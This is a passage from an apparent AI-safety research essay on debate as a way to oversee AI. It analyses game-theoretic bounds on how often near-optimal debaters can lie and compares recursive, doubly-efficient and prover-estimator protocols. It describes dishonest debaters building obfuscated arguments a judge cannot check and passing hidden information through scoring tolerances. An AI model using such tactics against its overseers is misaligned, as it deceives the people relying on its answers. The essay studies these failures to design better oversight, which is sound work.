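This objection is serious for near-optimal debaters, because their opponents do miss flaws. But the larger penalty also discourages honest rebuttals. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if Alice opened with a lie, Bob might concede for fear that she would answer his honest rebuttal with another lie. If the judge would accept her second lie with probability q, rebutting changes Bob's expected score by 1 − 2q, so he stays silent when q is above one half. Under zero-sum scoring the change would be 1 − q, and he would speak. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Each successful rebuttal also lowers the debaters' combined score by a point, so that score is highest when neither challenges anything.

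Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring with a single verdict at the end already favours honesty if dishonest replies run out before the debate does, because the honest side then gets the last word. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, since nothing in the game distinguishes an honest argument from a dishonest one. Demski prefers to assume that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find during training, but later added a note to the post conceding that it gives little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring.

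Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) make a newer case for cooperation in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They asked pairs of language models to find errors in another model's answers, and scored them with a measure that gives extra weight to catching every error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Only a collaborative protocol, which asked the models to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, beat the stronger model on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of competitive debate to a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the answer.

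Their experiments are evidence about how to prompt models, not about what training on each reward would produce. Their theory compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate, and it assumes that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge of the true answer. A trainer who can't check the answer can't directly reward that. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) also trains two models with a positive-sum reward, for the narrower goal of making responses safe without too many refusals. Cooperation may be the better design when people can measure the shared goal well. Otherwise, Irving and Kovařík have the stronger argument, because both debaters can then earn reward from errors the judge fails to notice.

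### A bound on payoffs alone

The proof uses no property of the judge, so it applies even if the judge ignores the debate and flips a coin. The game is then still zero-sum with a value of 50%, and every strategy earns exactly that, so a debater who lies in every sentence has no slack. With a competent judge, debaters can also earn nearly the same payoff with very different statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who pursue a hidden aim by choosing among strategies that win often enough.

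In an ε-equilibrium between two debaters whose rewards sum to a constant, each debater's payoff is within ε of the game's value to them, and their strategy guarantees them a payoff within 2ε of that value. Whether a debater can still lie in such an equilibrium depends on how much reward the lie would lose them.

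## How a near-optimal strategy can still be dishonest

If the judge has trouble following the explanation of what is wrong with a false answer, exposing the lie lowers the liar's chance of winning only slightly. A debater can then lie all the time and still come close to its best possible win rate. A game with two choices for each player is enough to show this.

### A lie that costs one percentage point

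Alice answers a question either honestly or with a lie. Bob decides whether to check her answer without knowing which it is. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob checks | Bob doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alice lies | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The rules slightly favour Alice, and checking a true answer reveals no flaw, so if she answers honestly she wins 60% of the time whatever Bob does. If she lies, she wins 90% of the time when Bob doesn't check. When he does check, he finds the flaw but often fails to explain it to the judge, so she still wins 59% of the time.

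The value of this game is 0.60, because Alice can guarantee that much by being honest and Bob can keep her from getting more by checking. In an exact equilibrium Alice never lies. If she lied with any positive probability, Bob would do best to check every time, since checking raises his payoff when she lies and doesn't change it when she is honest. But if Bob checks every time, Alice does better by being honest.

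Bob has some freedom. When Alice is honest, he wins 40% of the time whether he checks or not, so he can skip a few checks, as long as he doesn't make lying profitable. If he checks with probability c, a lie wins with probability

0.59c + 0.90(1 − c) = 0.90 − 0.31c.

This is at most 0.60 only if c is at least 30/31. So in every exact equilibrium, Alice is honest and Bob checks at least 30/31 of the time (about 97%).

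Now suppose that Alice always lies and Bob always checks. The judge sides with Alice in 59% of the debates, and she could gain 0.01 by switching to honesty. Bob can't gain by switching, because Alice's lies win more often when he doesn't check them. Their strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Alice's payoff is only 0.01 away from its equilibrium level, but all of her answers are now false, where before none were.

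Alice's payoff can stay the same even if she always lies. If Bob checks with probability 30/31, her lies win exactly 60% of the time. Lying is then a best reply for her, and Bob could gain only 0.01 by checking every time, so this is also a 0.01-equilibrium. Nobody could tell it apart from an honest equilibrium by looking at who wins.

### The ε/δ rule

Let δ be the cost of a lie, meaning how far the lie lowers Alice's guaranteed chance of winning below the value v. In the example δ is 0.01. If Alice lies with probability p and otherwise plays an honest optimal strategy, she is guaranteed at least

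(1 − p)v + p(v − δ) = v − pδ.

Her strategy is therefore ε-optimal whenever p is at most ε/δ. In the example, a larger p would make it no longer ε-optimal, because a Bob who always checks holds her to exactly v − pδ. If δ is no larger than ε, she can lie every time.

The table shows how often Alice can lie with a slack of 0.01.

| Cost of the lie (δ) | Highest probability of lying (ε/δ, at most 1) |
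|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 2% |

These figures are for ε-optimal strategies. In an ε-equilibrium, Bob's strategy may also fall short of his best reply by up to ε, so Alice can lie twice as often. Suppose Bob skips just enough checks to halve the expected payoff Alice loses per lie, from δ to δ/2. Alice can then lie with probability 2ε/δ and still be within ε of her best reply. Skipping those checks loses Bob δ/2 per lie, so his expected loss is also ε. In the example, Alice can lie every time with an ε of only 0.005, provided that Bob checks about 98.4% of the time.

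She can't lie more often than that, because the amounts that Alice and Bob could gain by switching strategies add up to at least pδ, and in an ε-equilibrium they add up to at most 2ε. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the payoff bound.

We can therefore infer little about debaters' honesty from knowing that they are within one percentage point of optimal play, unless we also know δ. In the example, cutting the slack to 0.001 would still let Alice lie in up to 20% of debates, but in at most 0.4% if a lie lowered her payoff by 0.5. Debate protocols differ greatly in how much they penalize a wrong answer.

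### How fast near-optimal play approaches optimal play

In a fixed finite game, near-optimal strategies approach the optimal ones as the slack shrinks. A strategy in such a game is a list of probabilities. Each non-random reply by the opponent gives a payoff that is linear in those probabilities, and the strategy guarantees the lowest of these payoffs. Plotted over all possible strategies, the guarantee is a surface made of flat pieces, like a roof. The surface is highest over the optimal strategies and slopes down from there at no less than some minimum rate. A strategy far from every optimal one therefore has a noticeably lower guarantee.

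Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm (2008), in *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games*, express this rate as a constant κ, the game's condition measure. They use it to bound the running time of an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to κ ln(1/ε). Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm for Matrix Games*, define κ as the smallest number for which every pair of strategies satisfies

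distance to the nearest exact equilibrium ≤ κ × gap.

The distance is the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The gap is the Nash gap, which is at most 2ε in an ε-equilibrium, so every ε-equilibrium lies within 2κε of an exact equilibrium.

We can work out κ for the lying game. Let Alice lie with probability p and Bob skip his check with probability s. Against Bob's strategy, Alice could win with probability 0.60 or 0.59 + 0.31s, whichever is larger. Her own strategy guarantees her 0.60 − 0.01p. The gap is the difference:

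gap = 0.01p + max(0, 0.31s − 0.01).

In the exact equilibria, p is 0 and s is at most 1/31. If Bob's strategy already satisfies the condition on s, Alice must move probability p from lying to honesty to reach an equilibrium. This changes two entries in her list by p each, a distance of √2 × p. Dividing that distance by the gap of 0.01p gives a ratio of √2/δ, or about 141. If Bob skips too many checks, the gap grows 31 times as fast for the same distance, so no other pair gives a higher ratio, and this ratio is κ.

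With ε = 0.01, the bound puts every ε-equilibrium within 2.83 of an exact one, which rules nothing out because no two pairs of strategies in this game are more than 2 apart. With ε = 0.0001, the distance is at most 0.028, and Alice can lie in at most 2% of debates. If Alice won only 30% of the time when Bob checked her lie, instead of 59%, κ would be about 4.7, and ε = 0.01 would limit her to lying in less than 7% of debates.

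Every finite game has a finite κ, but this doesn't tell us how large κ is. According to Mordukhovich and colleagues, the original proof gave no explicit upper bound. They derive an exact formula but warn that evaluating a condition measure can be as hard as solving the original problem. This makes calculating κ impractical for debates in ordinary language. A lower bound is easier to find. Suppose some lie reduces Alice's payoff by δ and no optimal strategy ever uses it. If Alice always tells that lie and Bob plays optimally, the gap is δ, yet her strategy is at least a distance of 1 from every optimal one. So κ is at least 1/δ, and a single lie that barely reduces her payoff is enough to make κ large, even if millions of other lies reduce it substantially.

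The straight-line relationship between gap and distance also depends on the form of the game. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related condition for games in which the payoff is linear in each player's strategy and the strategy sets have flat sides. This covers every finite game in which players can randomise. The paper also gives examples in which the relationship is weaker. In one version, two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and the first pays the second x⁶ − xy − y⁶. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0. If the first player chooses 0.5 while the second stays at 0, the first player loses only 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.05 would require a slack a million times smaller.

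A debater's win probability is linear in the probabilities with which it chooses among complete plans for a debate, so debates have the more favourable form. But win probability is not linear in a neural network's weights, so the bound does not show that a network that performs nearly optimally has weights close to those of an optimal one.

### The stability that debate would need

An advocate of debate needs assurance that near-optimal play is also close to honest play. The property that Awasthi and colleagues call approximation stability nearly provides this. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and measure the distance between two strategies as the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. The distance between two pairs of strategies is the larger of the two players' distances. A game is (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if every ε-equilibrium lies within distance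 Δ of a single exact equilibrium. Every game meets this definition when Δ = 1, because no two strategies are more than 1 apart.

Some familiar games are stable by this standard. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Awasthi and colleagues show that Δ is only slightly larger than ε in this game, so a slack of 0.01 keeps both players within about one percentage point of choosing heads half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 4ε for any slack up to 1/6. In the lying game, Δ is already 0.2 when the slack is 0.001, and 1 when the slack is 0.005. All three games are zero-sum once we subtract a constant from the payoffs, so being zero-sum does not make a game stable.

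Awasthi and colleagues also prove that Δ can't be smaller than ε if the game has an exact equilibrium in which some player leaves a strategy unused. That player could shift a probability of ε to the unused strategy. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, neither player could then gain more than ε by switching. In a debate, a near-optimal debater could tell a lie with probability ε even if it turned a certain win into a certain loss, so no penalty within the game can make near-optimal debaters perfectly honest.

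The converse does hold. Debaters who behave almost like optimal ones are also near-optimal, because any pair of strategies within distance α of an exact equilibrium is a 3α-equilibrium. But trainers observe rewards more easily than honesty, so inferring behaviour from payoffs would be more useful to them.

Approximation stability is also stricter than debate requires, because it restricts Bob's behaviour as well as Alice's. In the version of the lying game where a lie that Bob checks wins only 30% of the time, Bob can check anywhere from half the time to always in an exact equilibrium. The most central of these equilibria, where he checks 75% of the time, is still 0.25 away from those at either end of the range, so Δ can't fall below 0.25 however small the slack is. But with ε = 0.01 Alice lies in less than 7% of debates, and a user who only wants true answers has no reason to care how often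 Bob checks. A more suitable requirement would be that the probability of a false answer is at most some small number in every ε-equilibrium. The lying game meets this requirement with a limit of 2ε/δ.

When δ is small, a slight error in the payoffs can lead even exact optimisers to lie. Suppose the judge is a little more lenient than the designers thought, and a lie that Bob checks wins 61% of the time instead of 59%. Lying then beats honesty whatever Bob does, so Alice always lies in the exact equilibrium. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, give a general relation between the bound on distance from equilibrium and how well the equilibrium withstands changes in the payoffs.

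*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017) starts from the observation that the game people analyse is often only an approximation to the one being played. This is also true for a debate designer who estimates win probabilities from a limited number of human verdicts. If lying lowers a debater's estimated win probability by less than the error in the estimate, the designer can't conclude that even perfect play would be honest.

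### The Big Match

Near-optimal strategies need not approach an optimal one in games that can go on forever. The standard example is a zero-sum game called the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round Bob picks left or right, and Alice either waits or stops. While she waits, she scores 1 if Bob picks right and 0 if he picks left. If she stops when Bob picks left, she scores 1 in that round and every later one; if he picks right, she scores 0 from then on. Alice wants the highest long-run average score.

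Bob can hold Alice to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. The value of the game is 1/2, but no strategy guarantees her that much. Suppose one did, and it stopped in the first round with some positive probability p. Bob could pick right in that round and toss coins afterwards, which would hold her average to (1 − p)/2. So the strategy must wait in the first round. One round has no effect on a long-run average, so the same reasoning applies to every later round. Alice would never stop, and Bob could hold her to 0 by always picking left.

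Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that Alice can nevertheless get as close to 1/2 as she likes. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a strategy that does so. Alice fixes a whole number M and keeps count of m, the number of times Bob has picked right minus the number of times he has picked left. She then stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

If Bob picks left often, Alice scores badly, but m falls and she becomes more likely to stop. Stopping would benefit her if he picked left again. Over T rounds, her average is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). With M = 49, that guarantees her an average of 0.49 in the long run and slightly less than 0.488 over 10,000 rounds.

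A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 and makes stopping less likely after any given sequence of moves. In the limit Alice never stops, and her guarantee drops to 0. The snowball game has the same sudden drop when the player never runs. The lying game has the opposite problem, since very different strategies guarantee almost the same payoff.

Alice also has to take the past into account. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, notes that stopping with the same probability in every round is not ε-optimal for any ε below 1/2. Bob's coin toss is exactly optimal but needs no memory. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), near-optimal play is possible with a number of memory states that, with high probability, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but no fixed number of public memory states is enough.

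Neyman's main result is that the game can have no value. An endless series of scores has no single correct average, and for some ways of averaging that give no special weight to particular rounds, Alice can't guarantee more than 0 and Bob can't hold her below 1/2. The payoff bound is stated relative to the value, so it can't be applied in these cases.

Debates have a fixed maximum length, which rules out these difficulties. If the Big Match ends after a known number of rounds, Alice has an optimal strategy, which is to stop with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain. But each length is a separate game with its own optimal strategies and its own κ. A result about debates with ten turns carries over to debates with a thousand only if the loss from lying does not shrink as debates get longer. If δ were 0.3 divided by the number of turns, a slack of 0.01 would allow constant lying in any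 debate of 30 turns or more. For any given length, a small enough slack would still make lying rare. The order of limits matters here for the same reason as in Radner's oligopoly.

### Whether this is a Radner effect

One could object that constant lying in the example has little in common with Radner's cartel, which benefits every firm. When Alice always lies and Bob always checks, she loses a percentage point and he gains it. Together they gain nothing, so the outcome looks more like a mistake by Alice than collusion.

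The disagreement comes from two possible meanings of "Radner effect", one about payoffs and the other about behaviour.

| | Slack | Effect on payoffs | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds | 0.02 | Each player's average rises from 1 to 3 | Cooperation rises from 0% to 100% of rounds |
| Lying game | 0.01 | Alice's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.59 | False answers rise from 0% to 100% |

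In two-player zero-sum games, the payoff bound rules out a Radner effect on payoffs, but the lying game shows that a Radner effect on behaviour can occur in a single round. For debate, the effect on behaviour is what matters, because the user relies on the answer and has no stake in which debater wins.

The objection is right about motive. Firms have a reason to look for a cartel, whereas a debater facing a reliable checker earns slightly less reward by lying. If the debater lies anyway, the cause must be something other than the reward, such as a hidden aim of the kind Holland, Zhu and Xue study, or a habit that a one-percentage-point penalty is too weak to remove.

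But the reward discourages lying only if Bob checks reliably. If he checks 95% of the time, lies win 60.55% of the time and honesty wins 60%, so Alice's best reply is to lie every time. Bob would gain only 0.0155 by always checking. With a slack of 0.02, he can skip about 6.5% of his checks, and constant lying then wins 61% of the time, one percentage point above the value of the game. In general, when ε is larger than δ, a constant liar's win rate in an ε-equilibrium can be as high as v + ε − δ. Lying is then Alice's most profitable strategy, and Bob gets little practice at the checking that would stop her when his opponent is honest.

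Unlike Radner's cartel, the behavioural effect requires no repeated play, threats or joint surplus. It occurs in a single round with two choices for each player, provided that some false answer reduces the player's payoff by a small enough amount relative to the slack.

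## How large a loss debate protocols attach to a wrong answer

In the lying game, a near-optimal debater could lie with probability up to 2ε/δ, where δ is the cost of a lie. A similar bound applies to debates over a whole set of questions, but with δ replaced by the reward gap Δ, which is how much less a debater earns by answering wrongly than correctly against a capable opponent. For an argument with 100,000 steps, Δ can be as large as 1 or as small as 0.00001, depending on the protocol.

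### From slack to error rate

Suppose Alice answers questions from a fixed pool and Bob disputes her answers. The bound assumes that if Alice always answers correctly, she earns at least c on average, whatever Bob does. It also assumes that if she answers a share γ of the questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that holds her average earnings to c − γΔ or less.

Let u be Alice's payoff in an ε-equilibrium in which her error rate is γ. She could switch to answering everything correctly, which would earn her at least c. No switch gains her more than ε, so

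u ≥ c − ε.

Bob could switch to the strategy that punishes her errors. In a zero-sum game he gains whatever she loses, and he can't gain more than ε either, so

u ≤ c − γΔ + ε.

Both conditions can hold only if

γ ≤ 2ε/Δ.

With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, Alice gets at most 4% of the questions wrong. With Δ = 0.02, the bound allows her to get all of them wrong. The zero-sum property turns Alice's loss into an incentive for Bob, but the size of that loss depends on the rules, the judge and what Bob can find out.

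Some protocols meet the two assumptions only approximately. Suppose honesty can earn up to h less than c, and Bob's best strategy may let Alice earn up to η more than c − γΔ. Then the same steps give γ ≤ (2ε + h + η)/Δ.

### Searching a large argument for one flaw

In the simplest recursive debate, Alice supports her answer with q subclaims and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then supports that subclaim with q more, and the process repeats. After d splits, the judge rules on a single basic step. With q = 10 and d = 5, that is one of 100,000 basic steps in the full argument.

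In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the wrong count, so he leads the judge to the error. A false answer then always loses and Δ is 1, but Bob needs unlimited computing power. If he has no idea where the flaw is, he can only choose at random, and he reaches a single flawed step with probability 1/q^d. A false answer then wins 99,999 debates out of 100,000 and a true answer wins them all, so Δ is 0.00001. To keep Alice's error rate below 5%, the debaters' slack would have to be below 0.00000025.

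In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates with human debaters and judges, many on physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without doing much of the work of factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also insist that the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then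 sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of the test is far easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof is better evidence that there is none. They found no such distinguishing feature in the physics debates. They also describe a general way to construct these arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues both that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion follows from them.

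Honest arguments can look much the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims when less than half written out. The debaters disagreed most about a claim that one side considered almost certain and the other 96% likely. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

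They conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it when it is false. The argument must be either short enough for random checks to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws together could make it wrong. Both properties increase Δ, because a shorter argument has fewer places to check and a robust one forces a dishonest debater to put flaws in many places.

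The same experiments showed that the scoring rule can make Δ negative. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the correct outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities score highest on average. With logarithmic scores, the exaggerator averages 0.086 points less per claim than the honest debater. The penalty for slight exaggeration is still small, since saying 99% instead of 98% lowers the average score by only 0.004 points.

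### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the search by having Alice write out every step. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step, so Bob will find a flaw if there is one. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only moderate computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited resources, and the judge needs very little.

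If human judgements never vary, the honest side always wins, so Δ is 1 and the bound becomes γ ≤ 2ε. With a slack of ε = 0.01, Alice gets at most 2% of the questions wrong.

For judgements that vary between people, Alice states the probability that a person would agree with each step. In one example, she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she expects three quarters of raters to find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. In this version, a debater defending the truth wins at least 60% of the time, and one defending a falsehood wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent. Δ is therefore at least 0.2, and a slack of 0.01 limits errors to 10%. Repeating the debate widens the gap. If the winner is whoever wins most of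 101 repetitions, the debater defending the truth wins about 98% of the time.

The number of human judgements needed for the disputed step depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in those judgements, not on the length of the argument. If a small shift in the judgements can change the probability of the conclusion by up to K times as much, the number needed is proportional to K². The constants in the paper are large, so even with K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million judgements of a single step.

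With K = 1, the judge accepts Alice's stated probability if it is within 1/600 of the raters' average. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this tolerance to pass hidden information to the judge without affecting who wins. The amount per round can be tiny, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A protocol can therefore have a large reward gap for wrong answers but no gap for slightly slanted steps.

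The main drawback is the length of the argument: in the earlier example, Alice must write out all 100,000 steps, whereas in a recursive debate she writes only 50 subclaims. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the number of human judgements to one, but its running time still grows as q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short recursive format but doesn't require Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob states how likely the subclaims are to be true, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol in July 2026, after finding an error in their definition of an argument's stability.

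1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then picks yes or no with Bob's probabilities. If the result matches Alice's answer, she receives a small initial reward.
2. Alice declares Bob's estimate too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
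4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities sets each subclaim to true or false, and therefore also the main claim. If Alice had called his estimate too low, she receives the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that estimate, scaled by the stake for the round. If she had called it too high, the sign is reversed, and if she had called it about right, she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new estimate, and the debate returns to step 2.
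6. After d splits, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The judge then rules on the remaining claim, and the payment works as before with the judge's ruling in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice receives. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is the stability of the argument. With ρ = 4 and five splits (d = 5), the initial reward is 1/4096, the stakes for the splits are 1/1024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake for the judge's ruling is 1. Before the judge rules, Alice's underlying evidence has to come from a copy of her that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the branch she is on.

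For example, suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument to claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Bob can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he doesn't know which range contains the factor. He gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice gets no initial reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The random draw always makes one subclaim false, which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing from the split.

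She now picks one of the ranges, which Bob thinks is 90% likely to contain no factor. Suppose she says his estimate is too low and the range goes straight to the judge. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities Alice can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. If Bob uses it, Alice earns almost nothing beyond the initial reward for the questions she answers correctly.

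### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob could also be the dishonest one. Suppose Alice's answer is right, but Bob gives it a probability of 0 to deny her the initial reward of 1/4096. She calls his estimate too low. If he then rates her subclaims accurately, the random draw makes her main claim true, and he loses 1/1024, four times the reward he denied her.

To put off this loss, Bob has to misjudge the subclaims as well, but stability limits how far he can spread the error. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most e can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρe. With ρ = 4, Bob must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and the stake is now 1/256, so he again loses 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1024. In every later round his error can shrink to a quarter of its previous size, but the stake is four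 times as large. Waiting for the judge doesn't help him either, because the stake is then 1 and he loses at least 1/1024 of it. He therefore does best to give Alice's correct answer a probability of 1 at the start, and honesty guarantees her 1/4096.

Li and colleagues use the same measure of sensitivity and illustrate it with a literature review. Alice says that most of 99 papers support a claim, and that 66 of them do so correctly. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability e, 66e are wrong on average, so the chance that 17 or more are wrong is at most 66e/17, or about 3.9e. This makes ρ about 4. But if Alice relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

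The earlier version of prover-estimator debate mishandled correlations between Bob's mistakes. It limited how wrong he could be about each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. Suppose each of the 66 papers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that 17 are wrong is negligible. Bob could instead say there is a 3.9% chance that a random group of 17 are all wrong, and that otherwise none are. Each paper would still have a 1% chance of being wrong, but the main claim's probability would fall by 3.9 percentage points. The corrected definition allows for this by limiting only how wrong he can be about each subclaim's overall probability.

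The correction rules out the arguments that the earlier version relied on, in which errors shrink by half at each level. Under the new definition, ρ can't be less than 1 if the main claim depends on the subclaims at all. It equals 1 when any subclaim would be enough on its own. When the main claim needs all q subclaims, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals q. The reward gap of prover-estimator debate is then 1/q^(d+1), which is q times smaller than that of random checking, so the new protocol has no advantage for such arguments.

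### Why Alice commits first

The theorem for prover-estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies to it. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself, so her strategy must be fixed first. Alice loses nothing by committing to her honest strategy, because it earns its guaranteed reward whatever strategy Bob uses.

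In the approximate version, Bob's reply to any strategy is within ε of his best reply, and Alice's strategy earns within ε of the most she could get given how Bob replies. The two steps that led to γ ≤ 2ε/Δ still apply. They also apply to an ordinary ε-equilibrium in which Alice doesn't randomise, since Bob's deviation can depend on the one strategy he faces. But an equilibrium of that kind may not exist, and if Alice randomised, Bob would need a single reply that works against every strategy she might play.

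Bob may also need a lot of computing power. The bound on the size of his strategy grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits and η is the most that Alice can gain from errors in his estimates. With q = 10 subclaims per split, d = 5 and η of about 0.0000024, this is more than 10²² times n, ignoring constant factors. A trained Bob might need far less, since this is only an upper limit from a proof that a suitable Bob exists. But nobody can run the proof's procedure to find him, because it requires the true answers at every step.

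### The guarantee in numbers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use ε for a tolerance that they can choose, called τ here to keep it separate from slack. Their Theorem 6.2 assumes that for nearly all questions, Alice has an argument with stability ρ and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. If the slack in an Alice-led Stackelberg equilibrium is below τ/ρ^(d+1), her error rate is below 5τ. In this notation, the last line of the proof is

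γ ≤ 2τ + ηρ^(d+1) + 2ερ^(d+1) < 5τ.

The first term allows for the few questions on which Alice has no suitable argument. The second comes from Bob's imperfect estimates, and the proof sets η so that this term equals τ. The third is the general bound 2ε/Δ, where Δ is the initial reward, 1/ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096. For τ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an error rate under 5% only if the slack ε is below about 0.0000024. For larger slacks, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03 + 8,192ε, which reaches 1 and so stops constraining the error rate when ε is about 0.00012.

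A simple strategy shows that a better proof couldn't improve these figures by much. Suppose Alice answers every question wrongly and then calls all of Bob's estimates about right, while Bob's estimates are all correct. She earns 0, but could earn 1/4096 by answering correctly. Bob can't do better, because Alice's payoff can't fall below 0. Their strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with a slack of about 0.00024, even though every answer is wrong. If Alice does this on only a share γ of the questions, the slack falls to γ/4096.

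| Slack | Error rate Alice can reach | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.0000024 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.00001 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.00005 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.00012 | 49% | None |
| 0.00025 | 100% | None |

Multiplying all rewards by 4,096, so that honesty earns 1, would not change the limit on errors. Slack is a difference between rewards, so the same pair of strategies would also have 4,096 times as much slack, and the ratio ε/Δ would stay the same.

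Increasing only the initial reward would help a little. Bob loses 1/1024 by denying a correct answer, so the initial reward can rise to 1/1024 before the denial benefits him. That would make Δ four times as large.

The next table compares the protocols for an argument with ten subclaims per split and a depth of 5, using ρ = 4 for prover-estimator debate. The gaps are in units of the stake on the judge's ruling for prover-estimator debate and in win probabilities for the other protocols.

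| Protocol | Reward gap (Δ) | Slack that keeps errors within 5% | What Alice writes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate with random checks | 0.00001 | 0.00000025 | 50 subclaims |
| Prover-estimator debate | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 | 50 subclaims |
| Doubly-efficient debate, variable judgements | 0.2 | 0.005 | 100,000 steps |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgements | 1 | 0.025 | 100,000 steps |

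When nobody examines the whole argument, it is hard to avoid having only a small gap between the chances of accepting a true answer and a false one. Li and colleagues consider arguments in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. If Bob and the judge consult only m human judgements between them, there is always a case in which their chance of accepting a false answer is within m/ρ^d of their chance of accepting a true one. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single judgement gives a difference of at most 1/1024. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this limit because Bob checks every step. Li and colleagues also propose a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does.

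### What happens as debates get deeper

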